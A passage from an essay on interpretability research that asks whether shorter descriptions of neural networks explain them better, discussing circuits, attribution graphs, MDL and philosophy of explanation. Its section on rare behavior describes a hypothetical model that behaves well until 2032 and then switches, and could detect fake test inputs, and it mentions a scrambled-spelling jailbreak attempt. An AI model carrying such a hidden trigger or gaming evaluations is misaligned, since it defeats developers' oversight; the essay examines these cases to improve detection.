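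Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and the model writes two brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model write too few brackets. They were right, and very long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. So a short account of a circuit can predict mistakes nobody has seen yet, which a list of past answers could not do.

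These are favorable cases, because the researchers chose three tasks whose circuits looked simple. They studied the tasks by hand, spending about a day on each. Their accounts also leave out whatever else each circuit's parts do. The simplified bracket circuit has four connections, but its parts have 283 connections to the rest of the network.

For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger without adding nonzero weights improves both, but the researchers could not keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Their models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists both the size limit and the extra computing power as problems.

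Gao and colleagues don't expect the most advanced models ever to be built this way. They concede that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", as Lillicrap and Kording would expect.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, look for small circuits in existing models. They approximate a weight matrix by the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros, so each unit between the two matrices reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. They compare these units with transcoder features and with a variant of Bushnaq and colleagues' pieces. They compare circuits only between versions of a model whose losses differ by at most 0.001, so that no method can gain by describing a worse model.

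On tasks such as working out whether Mary or John gets the drink, their circuits generally needed fewer connections to reproduce the same share of the behavior. This held in models with up to 27 billion weights, but in the larger models they replaced only one matrix at a time. They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices only in GPT-2, and had to retrain the nonzero values afterwards.

### Graphs for single prompts

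Ameisen and colleagues narrow the scope further and explain only a model's answer to a single prompt. They replace the model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. Then they draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly the features active on that prompt influence one another and the answer.

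In a test on an 18-layer language model, a replacement with 10 million features matched the original's most likely next token on 50% of prompts. The prompts were fairly hard, chosen because the original model predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher.

For the graphs, the researchers correct the replacement by adding back whatever it gets wrong on the prompt. These corrections appear in the graph as "error nodes", which have no explanation. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original model, as a rule with its full residual would. A complete graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so the researchers remove the nodes with the least influence on the answer. For one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym, they got these results:

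| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is roughly the share of the influence on a graph's important nodes that comes from features and words rather than from error nodes or removed nodes. The first 27 nodes account for most of it, and going from 137 nodes to 236 adds only 0.04. By default, the researchers use the graph with 55 nodes. They also group similar features by hand and publish even simpler diagrams. They deliberately did not measure how much of the behavior these diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out parts that are necessary but boring.

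A graph with a completeness of 0.70 can still omit the interesting part. The graphs show what information attention moves between words, but not why. In one example, the model had to choose which of three options was the year World War II ended. The graph traced its answer, B, back to the text of option B, but did not show how the model identified that option as correct. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a companion paper from Anthropic, reports that the graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

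Explanations of single prompts may not combine into an explanation of a behavior, either. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". They found no feature, such as one for saying "during", that was active on all twelve.

### The shape of the curve in larger models

Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, measured something close to a rate–distortion curve for ten language models with between 7 and 14 billion weights. They treated each model as a graph whose connections are the contributions of attention heads and MLP layers to each word. Starting from the output, they repeatedly added the connection that carried the largest share of the signal into its destination. They did this for thousands of short Wikipedia passages and tested at 26 sizes how well the connections added so far reproduced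 the model's predictions.

About 0.1% of the graph was enough to recover the most likely next token, and 1% recovered between 40% and 60% of the total probability that the model assigned to possible next tokens. Recovering much more took about ten times as many connections. Over most of the range, each equal gain required multiplying the number of connections by about the same factor. The imaginary game in which the *k*-th rule matters in proportion to 1/*k* has the same pattern, so in this respect language models look more like Go than like tic-tac-toe.

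Even 0.1% of the connections is a lot to read. For a passage of 100 tokens, a model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer has about 5 million connections, so 0.1% is 5,000 and 1% is 50,000. Each connection is the output of a whole attention head or MLP layer, which would need its own explanation. Kervadec and colleagues chose connections with a quick method that doesn't guarantee the best choice, so smaller sets may exist. They also found that the smallest sets mostly captured shallow statistics, such as how common a word is. Less confident predictions tended to need more connections.

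An account of a network can leave out a great deal even when its error looks small. Bushnaq and colleagues' small language model has a loss of 2.71. When they kept only the pieces that their method rated as mattering on each token, about 205 on average, the loss rose to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. By that standard, the short description loses as much accuracy as the model gained in the remaining 88%. Keeping only the pieces with an importance above one half raised the loss to 3.02, which the model had reached after 8% of its training.

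They suggest replacing this kind of fixed cutoff with a function that gives descriptions at every level of detail, from the few most important pieces to everything the model uses. A reader could then choose the level of detail that suits the question.

### Idealization

Scientists accept explanations that are not completely accurate. The ideal gas law ignores the size of molecules and the forces between them, and people still learn a great deal from it. If we accept that as understanding, it seems unfair to require an account of a network to reproduce everything the network does.

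Philosophers disagree about why a description that is false in known ways can help. In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens argues that a good idealization distorts only factors that make no difference to what we want to explain, and so shows that those factors make no difference. In *True Enough* (2017), Catherine Elgin argues that some false models are useful because they draw attention to features they share with their subject. In *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), Angela Potochnik argues that idealizations are everywhere in science and will remain, because they help people with limited minds grasp causal patterns in a complicated world.

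In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), Will Fleisher argues that a simpler model that approximates a network's decisions can provide understanding in the same way as other idealized models in science. He is responding to critics who object that explaining a network with such a model misrepresents it.

Some philosophers include this tolerance in their definitions of understanding. In *Towards Ideal Understanding*, Hubert and Malfatti (2023) ask what it would take to understand something as well as anyone conceivably could. Their conditions include intelligibility, but require only "sufficient" accuracy and "sufficient" truth. They also discuss Henk de Regt's view that a theory's intelligibility depends on the skills and background knowledge of the scientist who uses it. If he is right, training or better tools could enable people to take in longer accounts.

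Lillicrap and Kording accept that lossy models may be useful for some purposes, but doubt that brains are much like gases. Temperature and pressure can replace a list of molecules because the molecules are interchangeable and their past soon stops affecting them. Each cell in a brain may be unique, and its state may depend on events from years ago. Trained weights also differ from one another and depend on a long history, so researchers can't assume that averages will describe them well.

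Under Strevens's condition, what we may leave out depends on what we want to explain. We can omit the adding network's 100 mistakes when explaining how it usually gets its sums right, because they make no difference to that. But only the mistakes matter to someone who needs to know which sums to distrust.

### Letting AI systems read the description

AI systems could read descriptions that are too long for people to take in. Lillicrap and Kording suggested in 2019 that future superhuman systems might understand networks that people never will. Gao and colleagues think that circuits for complex behaviors in capable models would be so large that people would need automated help to understand them. AI systems already write labels for neurons, as they did for Tigges and colleagues.

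An AI system that can take in a gigabyte of text can use a much more accurate description of the network than a person can. But when a person asks the system what the network will do, the answer still has to be short, so the system now selects what to leave out. Follow-up questions help, because the person then needs only the part of the description relevant to each question. They help less with dangers that the person doesn't know to ask about. The person can test the system's predictions, but may have no independent way to check its account of the weights.

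### Rare behavior

The shape of a rate–distortion curve depends on how error is measured, and researchers usually average it over typical inputs. Suppose a network behaves dangerously on one input in a million and sensibly on all the others. A description that omits only the dangerous behavior is still right on 99.9999% of inputs, so anyone using this measure to find the best short description would include almost everything else before the dangerous behavior.

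Hendrycks and Hiscott consider this loss of edge cases a serious problem for safety, because those are often the cases in which an AI system does harm. They cite the psychologist Bob Rehder, who found that asking people to explain things encourages them to look for general patterns and can make them overlook exceptions.

A rare behavior can be left out of an account even if it is easy to describe. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton imagines a model that keeps checking whether it is 2032. Until then it does what its developers want, and afterwards it does something completely different. This rule fits in one sentence, but on inputs from before 2032, adding that sentence makes a description longer without making it more accurate. A description that omits the rule would be accurate until 2032 and completely wrong from then on.

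Testing the model on fake news from 2032 might not reveal the problem, because a capable model could detect the test from inconsistencies in the news. Sampling ordinary inputs would not reveal it either, because the behavior is too rare to turn up.

Keeping the full residual solves only part of this problem. Suppose researchers test a network on a million inputs and list every exception to their rule. Listing where one exception occurs takes about 20 bits, so a 100-bit clause that covers all the exceptions shortens the total only if there are at least six. With fewer, MDL gives no reason to add the clause, and the researchers can leave the exceptions in the list without working out what they have in common. The list also omits any exception that never came up in testing.

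The choice of error measure can also hide rare outputs. Kervadec and colleagues measured the total probability that a partial model misplaces relative to the original model. If the original gives some token a probability of one in a million and the partial model gives it zero, this error is only one in a million. The divergence that Bushnaq and colleagues used would be infinite. Kervadec and colleagues chose their measure so that noise among unlikely tokens would not dominate the results. That suits studies of typical predictions, but a researcher worried about one very harmful and unlikely output needs a different measure.

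A learned dictionary is also likely to describe unusual inputs worst. Ameisen and colleagues studied a request for password-stealing software in which the user had scrambled the spelling to get past the model's safeguards. The model refused, but almost all the nodes for the scrambled words in the attribution graph were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. A graph they present as representative of their largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has a completeness of 0.80, but such a figure does not indicate how complete a graph will be for an unusual input like this one.

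An opponent can make a rare failure common. KataGo's trouble with ring-shaped groups hardly mattered in normal games, but KataGo lost repeatedly once someone learned to set them up. An account of KataGo that predicted nearly all its moves in normal games would not have prepared anyone for these losses.

One remedy is to weight errors by how much harm they could do. If the network behaves dangerously on one input in a million, and missing that behavior counts a million times as much as an ordinary error, then omitting it is as bad as being wrong about every other input. Even a short description should then include it. But researchers would have to decide in advance which outputs are dangerous, and would still have to find out when the network produces them.

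Hilton hopes that looking inside the network will help find them. The model whose behavior changes in 2032 might have three neurons, each of which detects a different sign that the year has come. Perhaps no test input activates all three, but someone who understood the weights could see what would happen if they did all activate. Researchers could also randomly vary details in the inputs, such as the name of the president, so that at least some inputs might trigger the change.

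Gao and colleagues suggest that an account of limited length should focus on the behaviors that matter most. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate the activity of each into that of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to close a string with the other type. A second test, on a different task, had a weaker effect. They propose training such a sparse model only on texts that involve an important behavior, such as deception or refusal. This should make an account of the same length more accurate for that behavior, but only if some of the texts trigger it. Researchers may not know which texts to choose for a kind of deception that nobody has seen yet.

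## Whether description length measures explanatory success

A description can include everything that matters and still explain very little, as a network's training recipe does. So the claim that description length measures explanatory success needs testing. It combines two claims, that a good explanation has to be shorter than what it explains and that the shorter of two equally faithful descriptions explains more.

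The claim that explanations must be short looks false when applied to a single event. If a language model refuses a request, one bit is enough to record that it refused rather than answered, and any explanation of the refusal is longer. A defender can reply that a good explanation also covers other requests. If a page of text, about 24,000 bits, correctly predicts whether the model will refuse each of 100,000 requests, it can replace a record of up to 100,000 bits. This reply is reasonable, since a reason that applied to only one refusal would hardly count as a reason.

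The reply doesn't help with facts that have no pattern. If a network has memorized which of 1,000 strangers own dogs, an explanation of it can be complete by Hilton's test without being any shorter than the memorized list. So a good explanation has to be shorter than what it explains only when there is a pattern to find.

Most of the objections concern the other claim, that shorter is better when fidelity is equal.

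### Choosing the language

The length of a description depends on the language it is in. The invariance theorem limits how much. For any two programming languages U and V that can express every computation, there is a constant *c* such that, for every string *s*,

|Kᵤ(s) − Kᵥ(s)| ≤ c.

The proof uses an interpreter, a program in U that runs programs written in V. The interpreter followed by the shortest V program for *s* is a U program for *s*, so Kᵤ(s) is at most Kᵥ(s) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, and *c* is the length of the longer interpreter. Because *c* doesn't depend on *s*, people treat Kolmogorov complexity as a property of the string and not of the language.

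The theorem gives only a weak guarantee for short explanations. Suppose each interpreter takes 5,000 characters, or 40,000 bits. The rule "add, then take the remainder" took 200 bits in one language, but under the theorem it could take up to 40,200 in the other. A change of language can't reverse the order of two descriptions if their lengths differ by more than the combined length of both interpreters, here 80,000 bits. The adding network's table and the rule with its full residual differ by about 85,400 bits, which is narrowly enough to rule out a reversal. Two accounts that each fit on a page differ by less than 80,000 bits, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that their order will hold in both languages.

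Someone can also build the network into the language. If Python had a single symbol for the adding network's 227,000 weights, the description of the network would shrink to one character. The theorem would still hold, but the interpreter for the enlarged language would have to contain the weights, so *c* would be more than 7 million bits. Hilton's surprise accounting has a similar weakness, because its totals depend on a somewhat arbitrary choice of what else the network might have been.

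The usual reply is to choose the language before looking at the network. Few possible networks have a short description in any given language, so a network that turns out to have one is unlikely to have it by chance. Someone who looks first can pick a language to suit the network, and a short description is then not evidence of anything. A researcher who tries 1,000 languages and reports the shortest description should add about 10 bits to identify the language used, and one who invents a symbol for the network should add the 7 million bits that define it.

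A rule against ever changing the language would be too strict, though, because sciences often advance by changing their vocabulary. Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, gives Darwin and Maxwell as examples. Earlier naturalists explained where a species lives by assuming that it was created in some place and migrated from there. Darwin kept the migrations but replaced creation with descent from earlier species. Maxwell's electromagnetic theory explained optics, diffraction and the forces between electric charges with a single pattern.

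Interpretability researchers coin terms too. An "induction head" is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and makes the model more likely to predict whatever followed it. *Evaluating Explanations* points out that models reuse these heads for many tasks. If defining the term takes 2,000 bits and each use saves 50, the savings equal the length of the definition after 40 uses. A symbol for something found in only one network saves nothing when describing others. So researchers can add new terms as long as they count the length of the definitions, and a good test of a term is whether it shortens descriptions of networks that weren't used to develop it.

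### What the reader already knows

The length of an explanation also depends on who is reading it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of starlight bending as it passes the sun. An explanation based on the equations of general relativity may be illuminating to a physicist but unintelligible to anyone else. Philosophers such as Hempel accepted this but held that whether an explanation is correct doesn't depend on the audience.

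The length of an explanation depends on what the reader already knows, though it is an objective fact for any given reader. A reader who knows trigonometry needs one line about the cosine of a sum to understand the adding network. One who doesn't might need a whole chapter first, perhaps 200,000 bits, so comparing the network to a clock would be a much shorter explanation for them.

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, from May 2026, tries to separate the part of the length that depends on the reader. It treats a network as a diagram of boxes joined by wires. A box might be a layer, a neuron or a piece that researchers have found by splitting up the weights, and each box computes some function. The compositional description length is

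L(wiring) + Σ L(box) + L(interpretation).

The first two terms measure the length of the structural description, which depends only on the network and how someone has divided it into parts. The last term measures the length of the translation of what those parts do into language the reader understands.

The paper proves that this sum is an upper bound on the minimal length of the explanation. Anyone who has the boxes and the wiring can assemble the function that the whole network computes, so describing that function takes no more bits than describing them. Applying the translation to the function gives the explanation, so describing the explanation takes no more bits than describing the function and the translation. (A few more bits may be needed for instructions that join the pieces.)

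Researchers can automatically reduce the number of bits needed to describe a network's structure by rearranging the network into simpler boxes without changing what it computes. The total number of bits falls only if this saves more bits than it adds for the reader, a condition the paper calls the parsimony criterion.

The paper has no experiments, but it works through one example, a small classifier that turns 64 numbers into scores for two animals and two colors. It allows 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each box or wire:

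| How the classifier is divided | Weights | Boxes and wires | Structural cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single box | 256 | 3 | 2,096 |
| Animal and color parts that share a box | 208 | 10 | 1,824 |
| A separate color part | 200 | 9 | 1,744 |

Separating the color part saves 80 bits. The paper argues that this doesn't make the boxes harder to interpret, which seems right, but it gives no figure for how many bits a reader needs to interpret them. If the new boxes had taken 100 bits more to interpret, the separation would have made the explanation longer.

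An upper bound can also fall while the quantity it bounds stays the same. Here the quantity must stay the same if the three versions compute exactly the same function, because translating that function for the same reader gives the same explanation of the whole, with the same minimal length. The route from the boxes to that explanation does get shorter. It may be what matters to someone who wants to know how the network works, but then the theorem about minimal length isn't the reason to prefer the separate color part.

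The reader's effort is the hard part to measure. The paper suggests a code that gives shorter strings to networks that people find easier to interpret. With such a code, any rearrangement that reduces the structural cost meets the parsimony criterion by construction, but building the code requires already knowing which networks those are.

### Rival accounts that fit equally well

If description length picks out the best explanation, it should help when several explanations fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations can fit a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and was trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

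One search started from the network's parts and tested every way of deleting neurons and connections. It found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, the search then listed the ways of reading the neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with their activity. It found an average of 536 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

The other search began with two algorithms for XOR, each built from simpler gates. Méloux and colleagues looked for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate results. To test a match, they changed an intermediate result in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. Both algorithms passed perfectly, matching the network in 159 ways in total.

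As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that performed their part of the task perfectly.

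According to Méloux and colleagues, simplicity could not single out one explanation in these experiments. They ask whether anyone should dismiss a completely different account because it uses one more neuron. XOR itself shows why that would be a mistake. Here are two ways to build it, with the number of connectives each takes in two languages:

| Formula | With "and", "or" and "not" | With only "or" and a single word for "and not" |
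|---|---|---|
| (*a* or *b*) and not (*a* and *b*) | 4 | 4 |
| (*a* and not *b*) or (*b* and not *a*) | 5 | 3 |

In the language without a plain "and", one has to write "*a* and *b*" as "*a* and not (*a* and not *b*)". The formula that is shorter in one language is longer in the other. Fixing the language in advance doesn't help, because someone could have chosen either language without seeing the network.

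Demanding more of each explanation works better. Two circuits that can each compute XOR alone may both contribute in the intact network, and then an explanation that mentions only one is incomplete. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network and to justify whatever it leaves out. Bushnaq and colleagues take a step in this direction by requiring that the output be preserved when any combination of the parts an explanation ignores is removed. Some of the 85 circuits would probably fail such a test. But these are stricter standards of fidelity, and they are applied before description length is measured.

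Counting bits is more useful against explanations that fit a network only because of an elaborate translation. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* cites work by Sutter and colleagues, who found that researchers can match any algorithm to any network unless they assume that the network represents the algorithm's variables linearly. Without that assumption, the translation between the network's activity and those variables can be so complicated that it does all the computing. Counting the translation as part of the explanation would usually make the explanation very long.

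There may be no need for a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues mention that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue instead that each network has one ideal explanation, in terms of the computation it performs. For practical purposes, two accounts conflict when they predict different results from the same change to the network, and making that change can test their predictions.

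### Flagpoles and shadows

A short and accurate derivation can also run in the wrong direction. Suppose a flagpole casts a 10-meter shadow when the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. One can derive that the pole is 10 meters tall from the shadow's length, the sun's angle and the laws of optics. This derivation is as short and accurate as deriving the shadow's length from the pole's height, but the shadow doesn't explain the pole's height. Sylvain Bromberger raised this kind of problem in the 1960s against Hempel's view that to explain something is to derive it from laws.

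The number of bits is the same in both directions. If *x* is the height and *y* the length of the shadow, then

−log₂ p(x) − log₂ p(y|x) = −log₂ p(y) − log₂ p(x|y),

because both sides equal −log₂ p(x, y), the surprise of the two measurements together.

Kitcher replies that we should compare whole systems of explanation instead of single derivations. We already explain the sizes of things by how they originated and what has happened to them since. This pattern works for flagpoles, windows, mountains, stars and living things. If we add a second pattern that derives sizes from shadows, we have one more pattern and no new conclusions. If we use the shadow pattern instead, we lose conclusions, because an object in the dark has no shadow.

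Kitcher then considers a cleverer opponent, who says that an object in the dark is still disposed to cast a shadow if someone lights it. A pane of glass would cast one if someone painted it, and the lining of an embryo's gut would if someone unrolled it and lit it. With enough clauses like these, the shadow pattern might cover everything. Kitcher answers that the result is a list of unrelated patterns joined by "or", and no longer a single pattern. Counting bits supports his answer, since every clause makes the rule longer.

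It supports him only in a language that has no single word for the whole list. Kitcher recognizes this. His ban on artificial patterns assumes that a shared language determines what counts as artificial, but he accepts that scientists sometimes have good reason to change their language. He therefore says the search for unity must also follow principles about which changes of language are acceptable, though he doesn't try to give a general account of these principles.

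The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a counterexample by the philosopher Eric Barnes that needs no invented words. Newton's laws let us calculate where the planets will be next year from where they are now, and where they are now from where they will be next year, using the same kinds of information. The two patterns are equally unified, but we think that the present explains the future and not the other way round. One could reply that fundamental physics has no preferred direction, so neither calculation explains more than the other. Kitcher can't say this, because he wants to derive our ordinary judgments about causes from unification.

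### Making changes to the network

People find out which way causes run by changing things. Lengthening the pole makes the shadow grow, but holding up a board to shorten the shadow doesn't change the pole's height. Suppose the data include 500 trials of each kind and a note of what was changed each time. A rule that derives height from shadow is wrong whenever the board is up, so its residual must list the corrections. A rule that derives shadow from height, except when someone interferes with the shadow, needs no such list. Description length now favors the right direction, but only because the experimenter's changes have put information about causes into the data.

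Networks are much easier to experiment on than planets. A researcher can overwrite any number in a forward pass and run it again with everything else unchanged. The order of the layers also settles some questions, but not all of them, since a later layer can't affect an earlier one in a single forward pass. Suppose two neurons in the same layer always have the same value, but only one of them affects the output. An account that mentions the wrong neuron is as short as one that mentions the right neuron, and it predicts the output equally well on every ordinary input. Overwriting each neuron in turn shows which account is right.

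*Evaluating Explanations* describes a formal version of this test, called causal abstraction. The researcher assigns a separate group of neurons to each variable in a simpler model. The explanation passes if changes to the variables correspond systematically to changes to the neurons. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, the measure of error can include the results of such changes, in which case a description has to predict them to count as faithful.

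This fits what some philosophers mean by understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on understanding describes Stephen Grimm's view that someone who understands how a structure works can anticipate how changing one part will affect the others. A short account that only predicts outputs doesn't enable its reader to do this. But more than one account can pass its tests, as both algorithms for XOR did perfectly.

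### Simplicity among other virtues

*Evaluating Explanations*, also by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, treats simplicity as one of many virtues that give us reason to prefer one explanation to another. It first requires any explanation in mechanistic interpretability to be about the network itself, refer to real things inside it, make testable predictions, and trace a chain of causes step by step.

An account that sorts a network's inputs into groups and states a typical output for each group would fail these conditions, because it doesn't describe any causes. We could still make it as short as we like by using fewer groups, and anyone could test its predictions.

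Several of the virtues that Ayonrinde and Jaburi list are already part of a two-part code:

| Virtue | What it means | Does a two-part code reward it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The explanation fits the known data | Yes, the residual is shorter |
| Co-explanation | It predicts facts better together than one at a time | Yes, the residual is shorter |
| Conciseness | It takes few bits to state | Yes, the rule is shorter |
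| Being hard to vary | No small edit improves the balance of accuracy and complexity | Yes, small edits make the total longer |
| Fruitfulness | It fits data that nobody had when they devised it | Only indirectly |
| Lawfulness | It appeals to general principles about networks | Only if the principles save bits elsewhere |

As an example of co-explanation, suppose an account of a network implies that ten yes-or-no outputs will all be the same, but not which they will be. The outputs carry ten bits of surprise when taken one at a time but only one bit when taken together, so the account saves nine bits by connecting them.

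Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation *E* hard to vary if small edits can't increase

log P(data|E) − k(E),

where *k* is a measure of complexity. If *k* is the number of bits needed to state *E*, and the logarithm is to base 2, this is the length of the two-part code with a minus sign in front. The physicist David Deutsch, who proposed the idea, wanted to rule out theories that people can easily adjust to fit any new result. MDL does some of that work, since every adjustment adds bits.

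Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three meanings of simplicity: the number of things an explanation posits, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. An explanation can be simpler by one measure and more complex by another. For example, Sheffer's stroke reduces the connectives of logic to one but makes most formulas longer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between valid explanations, but they say the right measure of simplicity for interpretability is still an open problem. They also don't specify how to weigh one virtue against another, so their list doesn't determine which of two explanations to choose when each is better on a different virtue.

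### When people prefer simpler explanations

In *Simplicity and Probability in Causal Explanation* (2007), Tania Lombrozo tested whether people prefer simpler explanations by asking them to explain the symptoms of imaginary aliens. One disease could explain both of an alien's symptoms, or two diseases could explain one each. Other things being equal, people preferred the single disease. They needed disproportionately strong evidence to switch to two diseases, but they did so when the evidence was unambiguous.

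In *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* (2017), Michael Pacer and Lombrozo found that people preferred explanations with fewer unexplained causes, and that the total number of causes mattered much less. So people may prefer a story in which one unexplained cause leads to three other things over a story with two unexplained causes, even though the first has more parts and probably takes longer to tell. This preference is close to Friedman's standard and differs from a preference for shorter text.

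The preference also depends on the subject. Samuel Johnson, J. J. Valenti and Frank Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, found that it was stronger for deterministic systems than for random ones, and for physical systems than for social ones. People seemed to take simplicity as a sign that an explanation had a high prior probability, and complexity as a sign that it fitted the evidence well. A two-part code similarly trades the simplicity of a rule against its fit to the data.

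People value more than simplicity in an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites two studies that show this. In Lombrozo (2010), people preferred explanations based on relationships that hold across changing circumstances. In Lien and Cheng (2000), they preferred the level of detail at which a cause makes the biggest difference to how likely its effect is. Suppose a model refuses 90% of requests that mention weapons and 10% of the others, a difference of 80 percentage points. If the difference is only 55 points for requests that mention a rifle, people would tend to prefer the explanation about weapons, even though the two are about equally long.

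None of these experiments measured explanations in bits or asked people about neural networks. They also tested what people prefer, which may differ from what helps them. Keil showed that people often think they understand how a helicopter stays up or how pedals drive a bicycle when they don't. A short account of a network could easily produce the same illusion. A better test would be to give people the account and see how well they predict what the network does on new inputs, or after someone changes one of its parts.

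### A definition, a ranking and a warning sign

Description length fails as a definition of explanatory success. The rule that derives a pole's height from its shadow is short and accurate but doesn't explain the height, and a complete account of a memorized list explains all there is to explain but is no shorter than the list. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that explanations are compressions that help people understand. That may well be true, but if compressions must help people understand to count as explanations, then length no longer defines explanatory success.

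Description length can be used to rank explanations if the descriptions are of the same thing, in the same language, for the same reader, and equally faithful, including when someone changes parts of the network. Under those conditions, a much shorter description probably captures structure that the longer one misses. A slightly shorter one may only suit the language better. Researchers could check this by measuring lengths in several reasonable languages chosen beforehand and trusting only the comparisons that come out the same in all of them. The adding network's rule and exceptions would still rank above the table, while the two formulas for XOR would count as tied.

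Description length is most reliable as a warning sign. Gross and colleagues' sub-cubic proof, for example, left nearly as many numbers unexplained as the network has weights. If correcting an account on new inputs takes as many bits as a plain record would, the account has captured nothing that applies to those inputs. A suspiciously short account should also be checked, because its language may already contain the answer. These warnings can be false alarms, since a network may have memorized facts that have no pattern, or a researcher may be using a wasteful code, such as one that lists the flipped dots in a noisy picture one at a time.
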